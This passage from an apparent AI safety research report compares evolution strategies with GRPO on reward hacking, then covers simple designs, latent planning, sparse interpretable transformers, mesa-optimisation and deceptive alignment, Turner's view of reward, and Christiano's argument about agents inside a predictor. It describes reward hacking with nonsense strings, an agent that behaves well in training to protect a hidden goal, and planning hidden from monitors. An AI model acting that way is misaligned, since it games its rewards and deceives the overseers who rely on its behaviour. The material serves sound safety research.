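*Evolution strategies* are a form of evolutionary search that moves a single model instead of keeping the fittest individuals. At each step the procedure makes N copies of the model, 30 in this case, and adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each. It scores the copies by the reward their answers earn, rescales the scores so that they average zero, and moves the original parameters θ towards the noise that scored well:

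θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ zᵢ εᵢ,

where zᵢ is the rescaled score of copy i and α is the step size. The comparison method was GRPO, a form of policy gradient that is widely used for language models. It samples a group of answers to each question and makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

One experiment measured reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For the request "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer is "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

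When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. Evolution strategies did not do this, even with no penalty. Their average rewards were 0.889 and 0.919 in the two settings reported, compared with 0.867 and 0.871 for the GRPO settings where hacking occurred. So they don't seem to have avoided hacking by optimising the reward less.

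The evidence is thin, however. Qiu and colleagues did four runs per setting, left the models that hacked the reward out of the averages, and don't say how many runs did so. They also didn't match exploration, because GRPO varied the words while evolution strategies varied the parameters and always chose the most likely word. A stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking, with an average reward of 0.911.

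The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples word by word, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that hacks the reward. The second is that evolution strategies maximise the average reward of the noisy copies instead of a single model's reward, so they favour behaviour that survives small changes to the parameters.

Suppose honest answers earn 0.8 despite the noise, while a hack earns 1 in the 30% of copies where it survives and 0.5 in the rest. The hack averages 0.65, so evolution strategies will favour honest answers. If the hack survives in 90% of the copies, it averages 0.95 and evolution strategies will favour it instead. On this explanation, the method protects against fragile hacks but not robust ones. The two methods also share an objective only loosely. They use the same reward function, but evolution strategies apply it to a neighbourhood of models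 rather than a single model.

This is consistent with the finding that evolutionary selection made the myopic agents worse, because the tasks differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could improve the conditions for its own next score. A model that answers "Red" has no effect on the next question, so selection can't reward that kind of influence.

### Side effects that nobody rewarded

Later work has focused on how evolution strategies affect what a model has already learned. This matters for safety because a model that loses earlier training may lose its training to behave well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the method is competitive with GRPO on the task being trained but gradually damages older skills, although the paper tracked only one such skill.

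In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. They tuned the settings of both evolution strategies and GRPO, and removed the penalty from GRPO. On the arithmetic task where evolution strategies had scored much higher in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the two methods scored almost the same (75.1% for 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% for GRPO). But evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 times as far as GRPO did.

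Most of that movement was random. Many combinations of parameters barely affect the reward, so the scores say nothing about them, and the noise accumulates. After T steps with d parameters, the expected distance is about

α × √(dT/N).

With their step size of 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 steps and 4 billion parameters, this comes to 87. They measured a distance of 87.3 after the first task.

After all four tasks, the score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. The score on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

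In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that large movements cause forgetting. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and found that other skills largely survived under suitable settings. Of the comparisons in this group, theirs matches compute most closely. They chose 32 noisy copies for evolution strategies and eight answers per question for GRPO so that both methods used the same number of calculations.

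They also measured how often at least one of several answers was correct. Models trained with GRPO on easier problems did worse than the untrained model with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. They had become better at the solutions they already produced most often and less likely to find others. Evolution strategies improved on the untrained model on average, for both single and multiple attempts. Keeping a variety of solutions is useful when one can check the answers, but it could also preserve rare bad behaviour. A behaviour that a model shows 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts.

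### How hard each method pushes

A fair comparison of optimisers should also match how far each one moves the model. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward. This method is a useful reference point because it uses a reward without changing any parameters.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward and scores higher than any honest answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers will select an exploit 0.16% of the time, and choosing from 1,000 will select one about 9.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward can reinforce the exploit each time it appears, until the model almost always produces it.

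The KL divergence makes this comparison exact. If no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u of the reward by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives a divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the agent that learned to say nothing had a KL limit of 20. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion conversations to move that far. A finding that selection causes less reward hacking than reinforcement learning may therefore show only that it optimised less.

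Comparisons that also change the objective are even harder to interpret. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO, another policy-gradient method, performed poorly because it over-optimised a learned reward model. DPO, which learns from people's preferences without a reward model in training, avoided the problem. But the two methods optimise different objectives, so the result is weak evidence about optimisers.

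Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, come closer to isolating the optimiser's effect. They found that the direction of parameter updates changes much more in runs where a model learns to hack its reward than in clean runs. They then restricted the updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the hacking in mathematical reasoning tasks and better preserved performance.

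Delaying a hack is a weaker result than preventing it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the small test worlds of AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), argues that such hacks result from optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model. If so, the usual improvements to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to remove them.

### Which features changed the behaviour

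An algorithm's complexity is a poor guide to its safety. Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test without an outer loop, while a REINFORCE outer loop passed it when the interval was a single round. The features with the clearest effect were selecting on results that a learner's earlier actions had influenced, and keeping each learner in the environment it had influenced. The evidence that averaging over noisy copies matters is weaker, because nobody has yet tested separately whether it explains the lack of reward hacking.

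Simple procedures can have these features too. Suppose a news company gives each of five recommenders its own group of readers for a month, then copies the most accurate one to every group. The company has built an outer loop with both features, even if every recommender uses plain gradient descent. Reassigning readers at random every day would weaken the advantage a recommender gains by changing its readers, though ordinary recommendations could still change them.

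## What a simple design can and cannot rule out

The optimiser is only one place where a design can be simple. People who trust simple designs may instead have in mind a small model, a short program or a system whose workings they can follow. At least five different properties go by the name of simplicity, and each can exclude some harm but leaves a gap:

| Kind of simplicity | A harm it can exclude | Why | Where it fails |
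|---|---|---|---|
| Few representable functions | Choosing actions by comparing several possible futures | No setting of the parameters carries out the comparison | A linear model can still change people through a feedback loop |
| Few computation steps, or no memory | A long plan made within one call, or carried from one call to the next | The model runs out of steps, or has nowhere to keep the plan | Each output can become the next input |
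| A training loop without an outer loop | Selection of learners that improve their own later conditions | Nothing ranks whole learners by their results | Q-learning sometimes cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma test anyway |
| Short source code | A harmful rule that a programmer hides in the code | One person can read all of it | Nobody wrote the learned contents of a language model |
| Components that people can inspect | A harmful calculation that nobody notices | People can find it and remove it | A credit score with a published formula can still push borrowers into insolvency |

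An outer loop can also exist without anyone designing it. If news sites copy whichever rival's recommender attracts the most clicks, their competition acts as an outer loop.

### What a straight line can do

Suppose a news site uses a linear model with a single weight to predict how many minutes of crime stories a reader will read tomorrow, and offers her that much. The weight is 1, so the prediction equals what she read today. The stories make her slightly anxious, so she reads them all and looks up another 5% elsewhere. If she starts at ten minutes a day, she reaches 10 × 1.05^30, or about 43 minutes, after 30 days. If the site had offered ten minutes' worth every day, she would have stayed at 10.5. Retraining raises the weight to 1.05, and her reading then grows by about 10% a day instead of 5%.

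This model cannot plan, because it just multiplies one number by another and cannot compare a future in which the reader is anxious with one in which she is calm. The harm comes from the feedback loop between the model and the reader, so someone who examined only the model would find nothing wrong with it.

Excluding planning could still be worthwhile because it might prevent a danger that Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well will probably learn something like a planning process, though not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. One possible answer in the post is to restrict the model family so that it cannot represent planning-like solutions.

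A linear family meets this requirement within a single call, but it can still store the results of someone else's planning. Suppose a trolley is at position x, and an operator wants it near 0. A push of u moves it by u, and the penalty for each step is u² plus the square of the new position. An operator who minimizes the penalty over one step pushes by −0.5x. One who minimizes the total over two steps pushes by −0.6x, because a harder push now also reduces the penalty at the next step. Both rules are linear, so a linear imitator can copy the two-step operator exactly without planning ahead itself.

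The imitator stops matching the operator when the situation changes. If somebody wires the motor backwards, an operator who knows this will push the other way, but the imitator will keep pushing by −0.6x. Each push now multiplies the trolley's distance from 0 by 1.6, so after ten pushes it is about 110 times as far away. The restriction rules out the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, where the agent skilfully pursued the wrong thing, but it doesn't rule out a crash. It also removes much of the reason for imitating a planner, which is that planners can deal with new situations.

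For larger models, it is not clear which designs are too simple to plan. A network with enough layers to follow a complicated argument may also have enough to compare a few short plans.

### Calling the model again

A restriction on a model may not restrict a program that uses the model repeatedly. Suppose the task is to find the x that makes (x − 3)² as small as possible. A gradient step with a step size of 0.1 replaces x with

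x − 0.1 × 2(x − 3) = 0.8x + 0.6.

This model is also a straight line. One call starting from 0 returns 0.6, a poor answer, but if a program feeds each output back in as the next input, it reaches 2.97 after 20 calls. The model is too simple to search in one call, but together with the loop it forms an optimiser. The same method works for the trolley. The total cost of two pushes is quadratic, so its gradient is linear, and a linear model in a loop can find the best pair of pushes on its own.

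Language models always run in a loop of this kind, because they produce text one piece at a time and read what they have already written. A model with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers of calculation in sequence before it chooses a word. Over 10,000 words the chain can reach 500,000 layers, although only the chosen word passes from the last layer back to the first. A notebook or a file lets the model keep a plan for longer than that. A model with tools needs even less ability of its own, since it can send a problem to a tool such as a route planner and follow the answer.

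So the exclusion holds only if the developers also limit the number of calls, the memory and the tools, and each of these limits makes the system less useful. Limiting what happens in a single call still has some value. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a model able to plan without putting its plan into words could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors it. A model with few steps per call has to write its longer plans down, where people might read them.

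Memory inside the network can have a similar effect to a loop outside it. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. Researchers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning without a separate model of the game to plan with. Yet showing the network the first position ten times before it moved, which gave it extra time to calculate, improved its solve rate by 4.7%. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds evidence that a Sokoban agent of this kind learned to plan even though its design included no planner, by applying a learned search procedure to a learned, implicit model of the game.

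### Optimisation inside a plain transformer

Most language models are transformers, whose *attention* layers let each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. Transformers can often pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Training may therefore have built a second learning procedure inside the model.

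In 2022, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that this inner procedure is itself gradient descent. A short sequence shows how that could work. Suppose the input is 8, 4, 2, 1, and the model must predict the next number by multiplying the last one by some factor Φ. The loss on the numbers so far is half the sum of the squared errors:

½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)² + ½(1 − 2Φ)².

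At Φ = 0 the gradient is −(4×8 + 2×4 + 1×2) = −42, so a descent step of one hundredth of the gradient gives Φ = 0.42 and a prediction of 0.42. An attention layer can compute the same prediction directly. It multiplies the current number, 1, by each earlier number, uses each product to weight the number that came next, and scales the sum by one hundredth: 0.01 × (8×4 + 4×2 + 2×1) = 0.42. More steps would bring Φ closer to the right answer of 0.5.

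This shows what a simplified attention layer can represent, but not what training produces. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences generated by linear and nonlinear systems. If the theory is right, an early layer must combine neighbouring items so that later layers can compare them. After training, a linear decoder could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50 in standard models with seven attention layers. The researchers conclude that ordinary training on prediction errors had produced a gradient-based learner spread over several layers.

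Later work limits how far this conclusion extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compares in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways.

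More recent experiments suggest that the inner procedure depends on the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had ten states, and the number of chains in the training data varied. When there were few chains, the network memorised them all and used the input to identify which one had produced it. When there were many, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the present state in the input and count which states had followed, a method that also works on chains outside the training data.

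With a number in between, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising. Its training loss kept falling while its predictions on new chains got worse. The architecture and loss function were the same in every case, so a developer could not have used them to tell which procedure the network contained, or to predict that it would change halfway through training.

None of these inner procedures plans actions in the world. A procedure that fits Φ to four numbers is an optimiser, but its objective concerns only those numbers. Evidence of planning comes from other experiments, in which the model's choice of a word depends on a later word it has not yet written.

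Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They count the model as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" causes it both to produce that word later and to choose suitable words before it. Being able to read a future word from the network is not enough, because one could also read future numbers from a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

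All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers found internal features that represented the planned word. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write a correct "an". When a model had failed to write "an", making the features five times as strong greatly increased its chance of doing so, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

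Longer plans were rarer. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, often identifying it in advance, but they did not shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, does shape lines this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly reports that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters hold information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line, while in Claude 3.5 Haiku it seems to move to the line break. These open models are small by present standards, and planning increased with size, so the results are weak evidence about what the largest models do.

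*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that signs of planning in two language models weaken sharply for words further ahead. But these signs grew stronger as the models' own output accumulated in the context, until the internal states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in future words in one model and almost all of it in the other. This does not yet prove planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, since a sequence that has settled into a pattern is easy to predict. It does suggest that testing a model on a single call can miss regularities that appear when it runs in a loop.

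### Short programs and powerful predictors

A transformer's training code is fairly short, but almost everything described above came from training. In a comment on the essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that if a system's source code included the fact that tyres are usually black, and all similar facts, it would be enormous and hard to follow. Otherwise, the code must describe a learning algorithm that finds such facts for itself. That algorithm may be simple and readable, but he pointed out that the learning algorithm behind the language model GPT-3 already was.

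Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, made part of this argument precise with a theorem about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

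The proof shows how to build, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. At every step, a program runs the predictor and writes the opposite of the digit it predicts. This program consists only of the predictor and a fixed piece of code that flips its predictions. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the extra code takes 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, so the predictor cannot learn all sequences up to that complexity. Any predictor that can learn them all must be longer than 1,000 bits.

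The bound is nearly exact. For n = 1,000, Legg describes a predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code. He also showed that once n passes a certain level, which he puts on the order of 1,000, it is impossible to prove that any particular predictor has this ability. A later paper, *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008), concludes that no implementable learning algorithm can learn all computable data.

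The theorem means that no short program can be a perfect general predictor, but it leaves open whether a capable predictor must be complicated in practice.

One limit of the result is that it concerns learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A simple program can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever.

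The sequences that cause the trouble are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit, for large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. It tries all programs up to a certain length and predicts with the first one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total, so nobody could use it. A practical predictor has to avoid this search, and one way to do that is to store a lot of knowledge in advance.

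A short learning rule can acquire that knowledge from data. The training code for a language model may fit in a few files, but the trained parameters also depend on a huge amount of text, so they can hold far more information than the code does. *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies Legg's result to this case. People use the model after it has been trained, when it is highly complex.

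The theorem leaves open whether a capable model's knowledge has to be in a form that people find hard to follow. Complexity in Legg's sense is length, and a telephone directory is long but easy to read.

The essay concludes that safety depends more on the objective than on the design. It argues that a safe algorithm has to optimise something that is safe to optimise, and that a complicated algorithm optimising the same thing may be about as safe. It adds that the training loss does not determine what the trained model will optimise, and suggests that the simplest algorithms would probably have this problem too. Short training code still helps in a more limited way, because a reader can check whether there is an outer loop, whether the gradient includes the effect of a prediction on the outcome, and whether the answers were fixed in advance.

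### Components that people can inspect

Byrnes would prefer an AI system's model of the world to resemble a *probabilistic graph* more than a deep network. In such a graph, each node stands for a fact or event, and the links record how strongly one bears on another. A forecaster of bank failures might have nodes for "rumours", "customers withdraw money" and "bank fails". He notes that it is hard to know what layer 100 of a 200-layer deep network is calculating. He thinks an unintended calculation is less likely to stay hidden in a graph, especially if other parts of the system constantly examine its nodes.

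In a small graph, an engineer can easily check whether any node stands for the system's own forecast and whether a link runs from it to the withdrawals. If either is missing, the graph cannot represent a forecast that causes a run on the bank. But Kosoy's learner could not represent such an effect either, and it still drifted towards predicting that every bank would fail. Inspecting the graph can rule out a hidden calculation, but it cannot rule out feedback from the forecasts, because that feedback occurs outside the graph.

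A large learned graph would also be much harder to read. Its nodes might not correspond to anything with a name, and a node that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts can need a table with more than a million (2^20) rows. Byrnes's preference is an intuition about which design is less likely to have something hidden in it, and he has not tested it.

Language models with very few connections provide some evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of readable components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

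They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do one of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. These parts, called *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One component detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and an attention layer copied this information to the end of the quotation.

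Another circuit counted how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and when they tried longer lists, the model closed them wrongly. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit let the researchers predict a failure under distributional shift, which they could not have done from a good score on familiar inputs.

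Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better methods could remove some of this extra computation, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". As a long-term aim, they suggest building interpretable models only as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes it easier to read but worse at its task. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, which eases the trade-off somewhat. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as difficult to keep models readable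 beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

Understanding the circuits also took about a day of a researcher's time for each of three tasks, which Gao and colleagues had chosen because the circuits looked simple. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the dense model and build a readable model of part of what it does. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a small dense one, with learned translations between their internal states. When they switched a sparse model's quotation-mark component from "double" to "single" and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They propose using this method on narrow but important behaviours, such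 as deception, where understanding a small part of a model could be worth the computation.

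## Whether a learner with a safe target can acquire goals of its own

Inspecting a network's components is most useful when two networks behave alike but work differently inside. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the first would walk to a door and the second to a chair.

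Adding blue doors to the training mazes would separate these two goals. Another of their examples is harder to fix. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. Because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, the training record contains enough information to show that the lamp earns the reward. But training scores an agent's actions, and an agent that aims to light the lamp presses the button exactly as often as one that aims only to press it.

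Even if the best-scoring behaviour is harmless and the system learns to produce it on every training input, the procedure it learns for doing so may pursue a different goal. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether this could happen in a system that only predicts.

### Searches that arise inside a trained model

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did all the searching. Most image classifiers don't search internally either. In a learned optimiser, training has built both the search and its objective into the model. No programmer writes that objective, and training keeps whichever one leads to good scores.

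Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration, though they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people plan for food, company and other things that used to go along with spreading genes, and some decide not to have children.

Search pays off when tasks vary too much for ready-made answers. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas the best chess programs look ahead from the position on the board. Hubinger and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning answers for N kinds of situation, or on building a search that contributes x bits in whichever situation arises. If the search costs f(x) to build, each situation gets

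(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a search uses 20 bits for every bit it contributes. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits. A search that contributes 10 bits uses 200, so each kind gets 80 bits from tuning and 10 from the search, for a total of 90. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 10 bits, while tuning and the same search together give 18. Imitating people across everything they do is more like the second case. The formula rests on assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable, such as that every situation needs a completely different policy.

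Inductive bias also affects whether a learner acquires goals of its own. A bias towards short descriptions favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of the turns through one long maze. A bias towards quick computation favours stored answers. But if search arises anyway, limiting computation can favour crude goals over the intended one, because they take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

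A learner with the wrong goal can behave well because it holds a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and cleans well because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. Once it learns more about the world, it stops cleaning. Greater ability makes this robot's behaviour worse, although its training objective was harmless.

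### Behaving well to avoid being changed

*Deceptive alignment* is their name for a learned optimiser that does well on the training objective only because doing so protects a different goal. They illustrate it with an agent on a 3 × 3 grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent plays five episodes. If it goes to B in either of the first two, the training procedure replaces its goal with reaching A, but nothing changes the agent after those two episodes.

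If the agent goes straight to B, it gets there once and then goes to A four times. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the remaining three episodes. An agent that knows all this behaves perfectly in training and stops doing so when training ends.

Outside the example, nobody gives the agent this knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, or it would go to B immediately. It must have some idea that a process is selecting it and for what. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training ends or because it can escape. They argue that all this is possible but don't claim to know how likely it is.

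Once an agent deceives, its score depends on how well it has worked out the training objective, and its own goal hardly affects its behaviour in training. Training therefore does little to change that goal, which may become fixed. Hubinger and colleagues call this *crystallisation*. The alternative is *internalisation*, in which training changes the agent's goal to match the training objective. They suspect that deception can arise in more ways than internalisation, partly because most goals that fit the training data are wrong.

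The number of goals a learner could acquire is weak evidence about which one it will acquire, unless we know how likely training is to produce each one. Infinitely many functions pass through the seven points on the curve, but the GELU network stayed close to the parabola as far as x = 6.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The office assistant that plans to seize the rating system already treats reward as its goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent. (By "optimization target" he means what a trained agent tries to obtain, whereas elsewhere in this report the phrase means the best-scoring behaviour.)

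Turner treats reward as an event that changes the agent. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the calculations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and finding the bin. It would strengthen a goal of getting the button pressed only if that goal had helped to choose the action. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It might even avoid pressing it, since repeated pressing would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

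Some theorems guarantee that a learner will reach the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the learner to explore far more than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A later note limits his essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

In the earlier example of an agent that can work or tamper, the average update made tampering more likely when the agent asked for approval of its own action. But if the agent tampers only about once in a million actions, nothing strengthens tampering until it first happens, and each reward for honest work before then makes it slightly rarer. The direction of the average update supports the usual worry about reward, while Turner's argument is about whether the agent will ever discover tampering.

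The main objection is that an agent doesn't need to discover anything so unusual. Human raters make mistakes, so even in ordinary training, doing the task is sometimes different from doing what earns the reward. A policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will then earn more than one that just does the task, which is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour it.

Turner answers that an agent can influence its own training. An agent that already aims for raspberries, which give a reward of 1, might avoid a blueberry with a reward of 100, because it foresees that the blueberry would change its goal. But an agent that can foresee this can also foresee the larger reward, and a critic pointed out that standard agents that plan with a model would go for the blueberry.

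The objection is strong, but training that rewards mistakes can give an agent a goal other than reward. If raters prefer flattery, the agent may learn to aim at pleasing them and not at increasing the stored reward value. Turner has since become less confident for a different reason. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

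Turner advises researchers to stop looking for training objectives that would be safe to maximise, because training is unlikely to produce an agent that maximises them. This weakens the argument that reinforcement learners will seize control of their rewards. It also means that we can't infer a trained model's goal from a safe training objective. Cohen and Hutter need to show that no goal other than imitation will come to control an imitator's behaviour, though they don't need the imitator to have imitation as its goal.

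### A planner without a time limit

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in four premises. Doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. An imitator will therefore learn "optimal" as the simplest description of some of the human actions in its data. In similar situations, it will then act optimally instead of as a human would. The optimal way to do something typically involves first taking control of humanity, so as to direct all available resources towards it.

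They reject the middle two premises. No human has ever acted optimally in that sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the wording is right. Even if human behaviour did look optimal in a few situations in the data, a model in which people act like ordinary humans most of the time and like perfect optimisers in special cases would be a cumbersome way to explain the whole dataset.

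This counters the argument as they state it, but Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* doesn't mention optimal planning. Krueger worries that the inexact copy of human planning described earlier might lack a person's limit on how far ahead to plan, or on how much any outcome can be worth.

Suppose, for example, that a person plans only 30 days ahead. Specifying that limit takes about five bits, so a learner that favours short descriptions initially gives a model without the limit 32 times as much weight as the correct model. If the correct model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each decision in which the limit matters, and the unlimited model assigns 0.5, each such decision multiplies the correct model's relative weight by 1.8. After six of these decisions, the correct model overtakes the unlimited one.

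Six decisions are very few in a large record of human behaviour, which favours Cohen and Hutter's expectation that an advanced learner will correct such errors. Krueger's worry remains where the data contain no such decisions. For instance, the behaviour of people without power would not show which limits they observe only because they lack it. Krueger expressed considerable uncertainty, and noted that errors in imitation may be harmless.

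### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

Paul Christiano's argument, published in 2016, concerns a very powerful predictor that weighs many hypotheses about where its data come from. In outline:

1. To predict a complicated world, the predictor has to take many complicated hypotheses seriously. It favours those that fit past observations.
2. Some hypotheses describe other worlds that contain intelligent beings.
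3. These beings may guess that a predictor somewhere is simulating them, and broadcast data in the hope of matching its observations. If the data match, the predictor gives their hypothesis more weight.
4. At a critical moment they broadcast something else. The predictor repeats it, and the false prediction leads people to build an AI that serves the beings.

Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers this possibly rather than probably correct for the systems people will build. They reply by comparing the lengths of the hypotheses. The beings would have to pick Earth out of all the worlds worth influencing, and then the right data from Earth. Relying on luck for these choices lowers the hypothesis's probability as much as specifying them directly.

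That leaves two competing explanations. Either the data come from a random important and exploitable world, or beings simulate such a world and broadcast the result. Cohen and Hutter think the first is much simpler because it leaves out the beings. They add that intelligence alone doesn't imply such behaviour, which uses many resources and has a very abstract benefit that the beings could never verify. If the second explanation were simpler, people should also suspect that somebody is broadcasting their own lives to them.

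A defender of Christiano could answer that "important and exploitable" is itself a complicated idea. A program that samples from such worlds directly has to define them, whereas beings who evolved in a simple universe could work out the definition for themselves. Suppose the direct definition takes W bits, specifying the universe takes U bits, and finding the broadcast there takes B bits. Picking out Earth and the data takes the same number of bits in both cases, so those bits cancel out. The hypothesis involving the beings then takes fewer bits if U + B is smaller than W, but nobody has good estimates of these numbers. That hypothesis would also have to compete with the plain one that the data come from people on Earth.

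Kosoy made a related point in a comment on John_Maxwell's post. A hypothesis that contains an agent can gain weight by predicting correctly until a single treacherous prediction would have irreversible consequences. The predictor would reduce the hypothesis's weight after that prediction, but possibly too late, so a good learner's usual self-correction offers little protection. However, Kosoy relies on Christiano's argument to explain why we should expect such hypotheses to arise systematically.

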